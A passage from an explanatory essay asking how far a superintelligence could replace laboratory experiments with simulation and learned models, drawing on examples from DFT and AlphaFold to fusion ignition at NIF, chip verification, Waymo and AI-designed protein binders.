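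The progress since 2006 supports titotal's readers, because theorists identified a missing effect and included it. mBJ also reduced LDA's error without the heavy computation that GW requires. However, mBJ's designers fitted it to measured band gaps, so some of its accuracy came from experiments. A superintelligence could probably improve on today's approximations, but nobody has good reason to assume that it would reduce the error to one percent for every material.

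### How much better algorithms have helped

The history of computing gives some idea of what to expect. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) separates the gains due to hardware from those due to algorithms in linear programming. An airline can use linear programming to find the cheapest schedule that meets a list of conditions. The mixed-integer version, where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft, is much harder.

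To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran one old program on both a computer from around 2001 and a modern one. They also compared the best programs of each period.

| 2001–2020 | Hardware | Algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 times faster | 9 times | 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

The speedups behind these averages vary enormously. One mixed-integer problem went from taking more than 32 hours to under three seconds, because the new program examined one case instead of 28,354. Another was solved only 57 times faster. The averages also leave out 149 test problems that none of the old programs could solve within a day. Koch and colleagues found that when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. They warn that developers had tuned the newer programs on some of the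 test problems, which may exaggerate the progress. Five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) described a similar experiment on satisfiability problems, which ran modern programs on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old programs on modern computers. It found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in solving these problems.

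Poisson's equation gives the electric potential around a set of charges. On a grid with n points in each direction, the standard method of 1947 took about n⁷ operations to solve it. By 1984, the multigrid method took about n³, according to slides published by SINTEF (2008), a Norwegian research institute. Multigrid solves the equation on coarse grids first and uses those answers to correct the finer ones. For n = 64, this reduced the work by a factor of 64⁴, or about 16 million, enough to turn six months of computing into one second. Under Moore's law, the same gain would take 24 doublings, or 36 years (Keyes, 2012).

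But a grid of that size has n³ points, and any method has to visit each one at least once. Multigrid already does a fixed amount of work per point, so no later algorithm can lower the exponent. Gains this large are also rare. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch et al., 2026) surveyed 118 important problems in computer science and found that approximation had substantially reduced the work for only about 20 percent. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems had polynomial-time approximate methods.

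Li and colleagues counted only methods with a guaranteed limit on their error. That would exclude DFT, which chemists use every day without such a guarantee. Their survey is therefore weak evidence about how many approximations work well in practice, but it does suggest that few of them will come with proof that they work.

### Why approximations need validation

With some approximations, a user can tell how large the error might be without knowing the answer. For example, a program can find where a curve crosses zero by starting with an interval that contains the crossing and repeatedly halving it, each time keeping the half that contains the crossing. After 20 halvings, the interval is about a millionth of its original width, and the answer must lie inside it.

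A DFT or force-field calculation gives no limit on the error from its approximations. A chemist can use a finer grid and check that the result stops changing, but this only shows that the program has solved the approximate equations correctly. To find out how far those equations are from reality, the chemist has to compare the result with a measurement or with a calculation that leaves out less.

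Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2016) describe two simulations of jets of fluid mixing in the upper chamber of a nuclear reactor. One model computed the large eddies, while the other averaged over all eddies and needed about 100,000 times less computation. After a small design change, the more detailed simulation showed the jets becoming unstable and swinging back and forth every 20 to 30 seconds. The averaged model did not predict this, and probably would not have even if it had been run for longer on a finer grid.

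A method that is accurate on average can still be far off for a particular material. One-shot GW with full screening has a mean absolute error of about 0.3 eV, but it predicts a band gap of 0.91 eV for silver fluoride, compared with a measured 2.8 eV. The calculation starts from LDA, which wrongly predicts that silver fluoride is a metal, and a single correction can't fix such a large error.

Measurements can also be wrong. For beryllium selenide, Großmann and colleagues calculated a gap of 3.98 eV, but the reference value was 5.5 eV. They found a later X-ray study that put the gap at about 3.8 eV, and concluded that the earlier experimenters had measured a different energy difference. A superintelligence could check much of the published record this way without a laboratory. But an agent free to dismiss any result that disagrees with its model can make many wrong models look right, so it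 needs independent evidence, such as the X-ray study, before it rejects a measurement.

An agent with a large computing advantage could replace some measurements with calculations. It could test a force field against DFT, DFT against coupled-cluster theory, and coupled-cluster theory against nearly exact solutions for very small molecules. Each test covers smaller systems than the one before, so the agent still has to assume that the errors stay small in larger systems.

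That assumption can fail even when the errors look negligible. Suppose a force field is wrong by 0.01 kilocalories per mole for each atom. In a 20-atom fragment, the total error is at most 0.2 kilocalories per mole, well within the error of 1 that chemists usually accept. In a protein of 1,000 atoms, the total is about 0.3 if the errors are random and mostly cancel, but 10 if they all have the same sign. An error of 10 is larger than the few kilocalories per mole that keep a protein folded.

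## Approximations learned from data

Researchers can train a neural network on solved examples instead of deriving simpler equations. A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the network's outputs are close to the known answers. The network can then estimate answers for new cases.

The training examples can come from measurements or simulations. A network trained on measurements can be more accurate than any available theory, but only if somebody has already done the experiments. A network can be trained on simulations without a laboratory, and it runs faster than they do, but it normally reproduces their errors. If it learned LDA's band gaps perfectly, for example, its gaps would be just as wrong as LDA's. The learned weather models are trained on reanalysis data, which combine measurements with simulations.

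### Paying once for many answers

Suppose producing the examples takes D hours of computing, training takes T, and each prediction takes c. The average cost of n predictions is then

(D + T)/n + c.

D can be enormous. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-core hours, or roughly 60 each. The laboratory says that networks trained on DFT data can run about 10,000 times faster than DFT, which would cut 60 hours to about 20 seconds.

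At that speed, a network has to make about 100 million predictions before it has saved as much computing as the dataset took to produce. Molecular dynamics reaches that number quickly because it needs new forces at every step. A single 100-nanosecond simulation with one-femtosecond steps takes 100 million steps.

An agent with a large computing advantage could use nearly all of it to produce training examples, because the calculations in a dataset can all run at once, unlike the steps of one simulation. At the speed assumed earlier for titotal's 128 cores, an exascale machine could produce the whole Open Molecules 2025 dataset in about ten days. An agent with a million such machines could use a much more accurate method, at least for the smaller molecules.

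### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

AlphaFold, from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known network trained on measurements. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that made the network famous. The paper explains that simulating the physics had proved very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, partly because of the "computational intractability of molecular simulation" and partly because the models of the forces weren't accurate enough. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to turn from physics to statistics by around 2010.

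The statistics come from evolution. AlphaFold's main inputs are the protein's amino acid sequence and an alignment of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a compensating mutation in the other. Suppose position 20 carries a positive charge in half the related sequences, and position 90 carries a negative charge in half of them. If the two positions varied independently, the charges would appear together in about a quarter of the sequences. If they appear together in nearly half, the two positions probably touch, even though they are far apart along the chain.

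AlphaFold keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. It repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also compares the pairs in groups of three, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A later part of the network starts with all the amino acids at the same point and moves and rotates them into a structure. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

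Physics has only a small role, at the end, when a force field adjusts the atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this adjustment removes impossible bond geometry but does not make the structure more accurate.

DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) describes a network trained on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the laboratory structures. This made the new network considerably more accurate without further experiments.

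In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. On CASP's scale from 0 to 100, where about 90 is comparable to experiment, its median score was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest targets.

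Training AlphaFold took less computation than a brute-force simulation of one small protein that takes a second to fold. DeepMind said the training used the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs) for a few weeks. Even at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, 200 GPUs would perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP in three weeks. By the earlier estimate, simulating one second of a small protein's motion in water would take 10²³ FLOP.

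Levinthal estimated that a protein chain could take 10³⁰⁰ configurations, but AlphaFold predicts the folded structure without trying them one by one or simulating the chain as it folds. Its success is strong evidence against concluding that a problem will remain unsolved just because the search or simulation would be too large.

But AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. Jumper and colleagues write that determining one structure takes months to years. Even at one month each, 170,000 structures represent about 14,000 years of work. The related sequences are experimental data too. They show which mutations kept a protein working, since organisms whose essential proteins no longer folded mostly left no descendants.

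Researchers did not have to repeat those experiments for each new protein. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins. According to its 2020 announcement, 180 million protein sequences were known at the time, about a thousand for every structure in the training set.

### From proteins to drugs

A drug designer also needs to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. The original AlphaFold couldn't predict this. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structure of the protein and ligand together, which researchers call co-folding.

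Progress on this task looked very fast. *PoseBusters* (2023) tested earlier learned methods on complexes outside their training data. The best method gave an accurate and physically plausible answer for only 12 percent of the complexes, a lower share than two conventional docking programs achieved. On a later version of the same test, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 percent of ligands within two ångströms of the right position, and 93.2 percent when given the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. These 2024 figures leave out the plausibility checks, so the improvement is somewhat smaller than it appears.

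Several groups have since built similar models. *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026) reports that open models such as Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3 now roughly match AlphaFold 3 on standard tests. In February 2026, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a proprietary system that the company says is far more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar complexes.

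### Complexes unlike the training set

A high score on new complexes can be misleading if they resemble old ones. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found that 87 percent of the PoseBusters complexes were at least moderately similar to something in the training data. They built a larger test, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes published after the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar models.

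For each complex, they searched the training data for the closest match and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The score multiplies how much of the protein's pocket the two complexes share by how closely the ligands' positions and chemical features overlap. A prediction counted as correct only if the ligand lay within two ångströms of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein were accurate.

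All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. They usually found the right pocket and predicted the protein's shape well, but placed the ligand wrongly. Several further tests indicate that the models largely remember ligand positions:

- When Škrinjar and colleagues copied a ligand's position from the closest training complex and adjusted it slightly, the result was often nearly as good as AlphaFold 3's for familiar complexes.
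- Boltz-2 had learned from more than 25,000 additional database entries, but was no better than its predecessor on unfamiliar complexes.
- The models did better with ligands that occur in many different proteins, such as molecules resembling amino acids.

A conventional docking program placed ligands about equally well at every level of similarity when it started from the protein's exact measured shape with the ligand bound. A chemist wouldn't have that shape without doing the experiment, but the result suggests that the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is ordinary and that the networks had not learned enough of it.

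Running the models more times didn't solve the problem. Škrinjar and colleagues generated 25 predictions per complex with each model. Even when they picked the best one by comparing all 25 with the true structure, accuracy fell as similarity to the training data fell. The prediction each model ranked highest was usually not much better than one picked at random.

Overall scores hide this weakness because most new complexes resemble known ones. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a competing model, reports that AlphaFold 3 gave physically valid predictions within two ångströms for 74.4 percent of the complexes in Runs N' Poses, and Pearl for 85.2 percent. These figures count a complex as solved if any of five predictions is right. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) covers only the least familiar complexes, those with similarities of 0 to 20, and applies the stricter definition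 of success.

| Model | Success on 90 unfamiliar ligands |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% |

The top two models differ by one ligand, which means nothing in a set this small. OpenDDE's low score is more informative, because *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) claims that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE's accuracy.

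IsoDDE reaches 50 percent on the least familiar complexes, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026). If that is right, much of the weakness came from particular models rather than a limit on learning. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, quoted in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, calls IsoDDE a major advance but says outsiders know none of the details.

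It is also unclear how much IsoDDE's performance depends on private experimental data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that such data were essential and thinks researchers can still get much more out of public data. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the company's results.

### Altered binding sites

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested co-folding models on proteins whose binding sites they had altered to disrupt binding. One was CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In the first of three tests, they replaced all the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills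 the pocket. In the third, they replaced each original amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

The four models that Masters and colleagues tested, including AlphaFold 3, mostly kept ATP in or near its original place, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The researchers then made the same three changes to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. For each change, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

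To check what should have happened, they simulated the altered CDK2 with molecular dynamics, using a technique that speeds up binding and unbinding. ATP spent 61 percent of the time bound to the normal protein and 42 percent bound to the glycine version. It never stayed bound to the other two, so keeping it in those was a mistake, though keeping it in the glycine version may not have been. They did not run this check on all 285 complexes, and in some of them the ligand might really have stayed bound.

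The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, which weakens its binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, although in the simulation the sugar was still bound 81 percent of the time. After the second, the simulated sugar was bound 6 percent of the time.

A likely cause of the errors is AlphaFold's search for related sequences, which makes its predictions accurate for natural proteins but can make them wrong for artificial ones. Changing a dozen amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so most of the network's input still describes a protein that binds ATP.

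Kim, Correy and colleagues report a more favourable test in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026). They compared predictions with unpublished laboratory structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the ligands correctly and Boltz-2 placed 53 percent, compared with 40 percent for a docking program that held the protein rigid. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend on how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

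But up to 326 structures of Mac1 with ligands were already public. When a ligand forced the protein into a less common shape, AlphaFold 3 usually failed to predict that shape. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein swung open. Networks of this kind can therefore save chemists many experiments on a well-studied protein, but they are much less reliable on a new one.

### Predicting what genes do

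Biologists have also trained neural networks to predict how a cell responds when genes are switched on or off. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, far too many to test in the laboratory. Biologists first train some of these networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells.

In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such networks with very simple formulas. They used an experiment in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 genes singly and of 124 pairs. The networks could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The simplest rival formula just added up the effects of the two genes:

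change from A and B together = change from A + change from B.

None of the networks predicted the pairs as accurately as this formula, which uses no data on pairs. The networks also failed to identify the pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum. Predictions would be most valuable for those pairs, because addition gets them wrong.

Henry Miller and colleagues replied that the usual measures of error are misleading. Most genes barely change in such experiments, so a model can score well by predicting the same average response every time. Miller's team found that networks did beat the average response on measures designed to correct for this. The networks had therefore learned something, but beating an average is much easier than predicting how two genes interact.

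### Networks trained on quantum calculations

For molecules and materials, simulations can supply the examples that laboratories can't. An interatomic potential gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, as a force field does, but a learned one replaces the springs and charges with a network. Most write the energy as a sum over atoms,

E = Σ Eᵢ(positions and types of the atoms near atom i),

and get the forces from how E changes as atoms move. A network can therefore learn from small systems and then simulate much larger ones, as long as the neighbourhoods are similar. The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, much more slowly than for DFT. Unlike an ordinary force field, such a network can also represent bonds that break, if the examples include them.

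"Universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table. In 2025 Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three of them systematically underestimated how strongly the energy rises when atoms move away from their stable positions, because most training examples came from crystals near stability. Atoms in a simulation would then move too easily. At room temperature, a barrier 0.1 eV too low makes an atom jump across it almost 50 times too often. Deng and colleagues largely corrected the error with a few extra DFT calculations, so in this case the agent would need more computation but no experiments.

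A potential that ignores everything beyond a few ångströms also misses the long-range forces between charges. Even one that matched its DFT training data perfectly would still have DFT's errors.

Learning from a better theory is one way around that last problem. Skala, which Microsoft Research presented in 2025, is a neural network for Eₓ꜀, the one term in DFT whose exact form is unknown. It was trained on energies of small molecules from coupled-cluster calculations, a highly accurate wave-function method. On a standard test of the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, its typical error was about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists usually consider accurate enough. A DFT calculation with Skala takes about as long as one with an ordinary approximation.

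Skala supports the case for simulation better than AlphaFold does, because most of the knowledge built into it came from computation. Its designers still used measurements and independent calculations to test it. It also relies on a separate correction for the van der Waals attraction. Good results on small molecules of light elements do not establish that it is accurate for metals or crystals.

### Proteins in motion

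AlphaFold predicts one shape, but many proteins switch between several. BioEmu, another Microsoft network from 2025, generates these shapes in roughly the proportions in which they would occur, without the long series of steps that molecular dynamics needs. It generates each shape independently, so a thousand processors can produce a thousand times as many as one.

BioEmu learned from known and predicted protein structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion, and about half a million laboratory measurements of protein stability. The measurements let it correct some of the force field's errors. Based on the earlier estimate for a small protein, the simulations would have taken about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Once trained, BioEmu can produce thousands of protein shapes an hour on one GPU.

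BioEmu estimates differences in free energy, which determine how often a protein takes each shape, to within about one kilocalorie per mole. An error of that size changes the predicted ratio of folded to unfolded protein about fivefold. BioEmu also generates the shapes in no time order, so it can't be used to predict how long a protein takes to switch between them. The 2025 version handled single protein chains and left out drugs, membranes and changes of temperature.

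### When learning can work

The number of examples a network needs depends on how much structure the cases share, not on how many cases there are. If the molecules a chemist might test were active or inactive at random, a network trained on half of them could predict the others no better than chance. But if each chemical group adds a fixed amount to the binding strength, as in the earlier drug example, a few hundred tests are enough to predict the binding strength of all 10²⁶ molecules.

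Good ciphers resemble the random case, because their designers make sure that trying one key reveals nothing useful about the next. Natural proteins are at the other extreme, because they reuse a limited number of folds and evolution has left billions of related sequences from which models can infer which amino acids touch. Learned potentials work because the same atomic neighbourhoods recur in many materials.

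Shared structure helps a network only if the network can learn it from the training data. The same physical forces hold every drug in its pocket, but Škrinjar and colleagues point out that there are few measured structures of drug-like molecules in different pockets, and nothing equivalent to the related sequences available for proteins. They suggest adding laboratory data from drug companies or building more physics into the networks. A superintelligence might also find patterns in the existing data that today's networks miss, as IsoDDE may already have done.

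To check whether a learned approximation works on cases unlike its training data, a superintelligence would need correct answers for those cases. Škrinjar and colleagues could measure the failures of co-folding because laboratories had already determined the 2,600 structures. Nobody has such data for a kind of molecular machine that has never been built. A superintelligence could train and test a network on simulations instead, but if the training and test simulations shared an error, the network would pass the test and still be wrong.

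## Where simulation has replaced experiment, and where it has not

Engineers and scientists already use simulation in place of many physical tests, but how well it works varies widely. Its success depends largely on whether they know the laws involved, can compute what follows from them, and have measurements to check the results against.

### Weapons, cars and wings

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 1992. The directors of its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. They rely on supercomputer simulations, inspections of ageing weapons, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

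The country had already carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its official count, and officials trust the simulations largely because of those tests. Simulations of laser fusion failed in 2012, but Christopher Deeney of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the stockpile, told Physics Today that the weapon codes were still dependable. His reason was that the agency could tie them to "the large number of historic nuclear tests" (*NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, 2012). Scientific American reported that the NNSA also wanted new laser experiments to produce more data for validating the weapon codes.

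Carmakers simulate many crashes of a new model before they crash a real one. A program divides the car's body into millions of small pieces, then uses Newton's laws and the measured strengths of steel and plastic to work out how each piece bends or tears. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, now counts some simulated crashes towards a car's score, but only after the manufacturer shows that its simulation matches physical tests.

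American rules let an aircraft maker prove a structure's strength by calculation alone only if it resembles structures for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". In 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 until it broke. The wing had to hold 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, but it failed at about 1.45 times. Airbus's calculations had overestimated the wing's strength by only about 3 percent, which is very accurate for a simulation, but the wing was still too weak to pass. Airbus strengthened the wing and used the test to correct its model, and regulators did not require it to break another one.

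### Codes that predicted ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The resulting X-rays blast away the outside of a tiny capsule in the cylinder, and the recoil crushes the capsule's hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. Ignition means the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

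Physicists know the laws that govern fusion implosions, but the codes they use to simulate them combine many approximations. These codes indicated that capsules at the National Ignition Facility would ignite, or at least come close, during a two-year campaign that ended in September 2012, but none did. Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarised a federal review that found "a significant lack of fidelity" in the simulations. The capsules imploded more slowly than expected, and designers had to adjust the calculated X-rays by up to 60 percent to match the measurements. The design required an implosion speed of 370 kilometres per second, but above 300, capsule material mixed with the fuel and spoiled the fusion. The reviewers worried most that the codes were of little use for choosing the next experiment.

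In 2012, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's fastest computer, Sequoia, was about a billion times as fast as the CDC 7600 of the 1970s, according to a chart by the laboratory (2025).

Extra computing power did help once researchers knew which flaws to include. Daniel Clark and colleagues later simulated a shot from March 2012, adding flaws such as uneven X-rays and the thin membrane that holds the capsule in place. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) reproduce the results in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*.

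| What the simulation included | Neutrons produced |
|---|---|
| A perfectly symmetrical capsule | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| The membrane only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| All the flaws, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All the flaws, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Measured in the experiment | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The simulated ideal capsule produced almost 80 times as many neutrons as the real one, while the full simulation came within about 40 percent of the real count. But Clark's team already had the measurements when they ran these simulations. In May 2016 the NNSA still questioned whether NIF could achieve ignition in its existing form, according to the American Institute of Physics.

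### A forecast fitted to past shots

In August 2021 a NIF shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Attempts to repeat it showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and the laser pulses.

The Livermore team used these repeats to estimate how much a shot could vary. For each repeat, they worked out which hidden flaws, such as lopsided compression or mixing, would make a simulation match the measurements. This takes about a million trial runs, so they trained a neural network on some 30,000 simulations and ran that instead. They then applied the same spread of flaws to a new design with a thicker capsule wall and 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

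A few days before the shot of 5 December 2022, the team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the laboratory's leaders that the chance of ignition was 50.2 percent. The 2021 design had a 17.3 percent chance, according to the laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The December shot released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times the laser energy.

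Later accounts give different odds. Kustowski and colleagues put them at 48 percent for the 2022 shot and 7 percent for the 2021 one. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the model, and Gizmodo reports a probability of 74 percent from that paper. The shot can't settle which figure was best, because a success is only about 1.5 times as likely at 74 percent as at 50.

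Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, said after the shot that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. Kustowski and colleagues report that further shots with the new design also matched the predictions, which is better evidence. But the team estimated the flaws from shots that had come close to ignition, so nobody could have built the model in 2012. The model is most useful for choosing among designs, since NIF can fire only about ten full-scale fusion shots a year.

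### Chips that pass every check

Chip designers know the rules that a chip's logic follows better than fusion physicists know the laws they work with, because people invented those rules. A program can compute exactly what the logic should do at each clock tick. Fabricating a faulty chip is expensive, so companies simulate heavily beforehand. Yet only 5 percent of the chip engineers surveyed in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported "first-silicon success", meaning that the first fabricated version was good enough for production.

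That rate was between 30 and 33 percent in most surveys from 2010 to 2020, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. It then fell to 24 percent, and to 14 percent in the 2024 survey, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The surveyors changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so part of the long decline may not be real. But they used the same method in 2024 and 2026, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. The latest survey covered 320 people working on such chips.

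Nobody can check every state of a chip, since even 1,000 bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible states. Simulation is also slow. A program that computes 1,000 clock ticks a second needs more than 11 days to simulate one second of a chip that runs at a billion ticks a second. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that a product can fail even when every part of its chip passes its checks, because software, hardware and power use interact in ways that engineers first see in the finished chip. The survey doesn't establish which of these problems caused the decline.

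Even so, simulation has replaced most of the trial and error in chip design. A company that fabricates three versions of a chip would need far more if it could find mistakes only by testing physical chips.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

Timothy B. Lee argues that people who build a simulator tend to leave out the failures they don't know about. In Understanding AI, he imagines an AI system that learns to design rockets by launching simulated ones. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator's builders have to choose which details to omit. They might omit the way fuel sloshing in a tank can push the rocket off course, or the chance that someone orders a part that can't withstand extreme temperatures. Engineers who understood such a problem well enough to simulate it could usually avoid it in the real rocket.

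SpaceX lost its second rocket to sloshing fuel in 2007. Its engineers knew that fuel could slosh but had judged the risk to be small, which shows that a plan can leave out even a familiar problem.

Lee's other example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on roads and 20 billion in simulation. Its cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they had trouble following directions from police officers, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. They also didn't yet carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver.

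Waymo began offering freeway rides in 2025, so that limit was temporary. But in December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The software could handle a single dark traffic light. Waymo said its cars had sent so many requests for confirmation at once that its staff could not answer them quickly.

Lee's argument is strongest where people have to list in advance what a simulator contains. But a simulation based on physical laws can produce effects that nobody listed. If a program computes how liquid fuel moves, the simulated fuel will slosh whether or not the programmer expected it. A superintelligence could also simulate small parts of a machine in more detail to look for effects that its main model lacks. That wouldn't reveal a supplier's mistake, a crowd's reaction to a power cut, or an unknown material property.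 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) likewise says that fusion models can't include physics that nobody knows yet.

### Fewer candidates to test

Good predictions can spare chemists most of the failed experiments in a search, even if they still have to do the final experiment. One example is the design of protein binders, which are small proteins that stick to a chosen target. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington tested tens of thousands of designs per target, and usually fewer than 1 percent of them worked. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported that an average of 46 percent of designs worked across 12 targets when they used BindCraft, a program that uses AlphaFold to design binders.

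Anthropic tested whether its AI model Claude could run such design software with little human help. The company's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports hit rates of over 20 percent across 15 targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) gives the total as 354 binders from 1,320 designs, or 27 percent, and says that 10 to 15 percent is typical. BindCraft's results suggest that the typical rate is higher, though groups choose different targets and define a hit differently.

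If a fraction h of designs work, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If 27 percent of protein designs work, a laboratory that tests ten has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that does. If only 0.1 percent work, it has to test about 3,100 for the same chance, so better predictions save it nearly all the testing.

Claude's hit rate varied widely between targets, from zero to as high as 90 percent, and it found no binder for one of the 15 targets. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that one Claude model reached 40 percent for a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition. The entrants may have had older software, so this comparison doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic reported the results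 itself, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes.

### Predicted materials and robot laboratories

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that it had used a neural network called GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 should be stable. A crystal counts as stable here if no mixture of other known materials has less energy. GNoME learned from DFT calculations. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals.

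The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were minor variations on known materials. A chemist can also know that a crystal is stable without knowing how to make it or whether anyone would want it.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted materials and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software analysed the results and chose new recipes. But a group including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In many cases, two metals predicted to occupy separate sites in the crystal were probably mixed at random, and chemists already knew the mixed version.

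This error arose because the predictions described perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero and so left out the effect of disorder. If two metals share their sites equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 per site. At 1,000 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a furnace, that is about 0.06 eV, which can be enough to decide which crystal forms.

Robots have produced clearer results when a measurement directly shows whether an attempt succeeded. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture that made hydrogen from water six times as fast as the one it started with. In 2026 OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. After more than 36,000 reactions, the two companies reported a 40 percent cut in the cost of making a test protein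 without living cells. People still had to prepare materials and supervise the equipment.

An automated laboratory makes experiments cheaper and lets many of them run at once, but it cannot speed up physical processes such as slow reactions. At A-Lab's pace, trying to make all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take about 300 years, or about three years with a hundred such laboratories.

### The disputed enzyme

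Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery that relied on existing measurements instead of simulation. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 candidates to study further.

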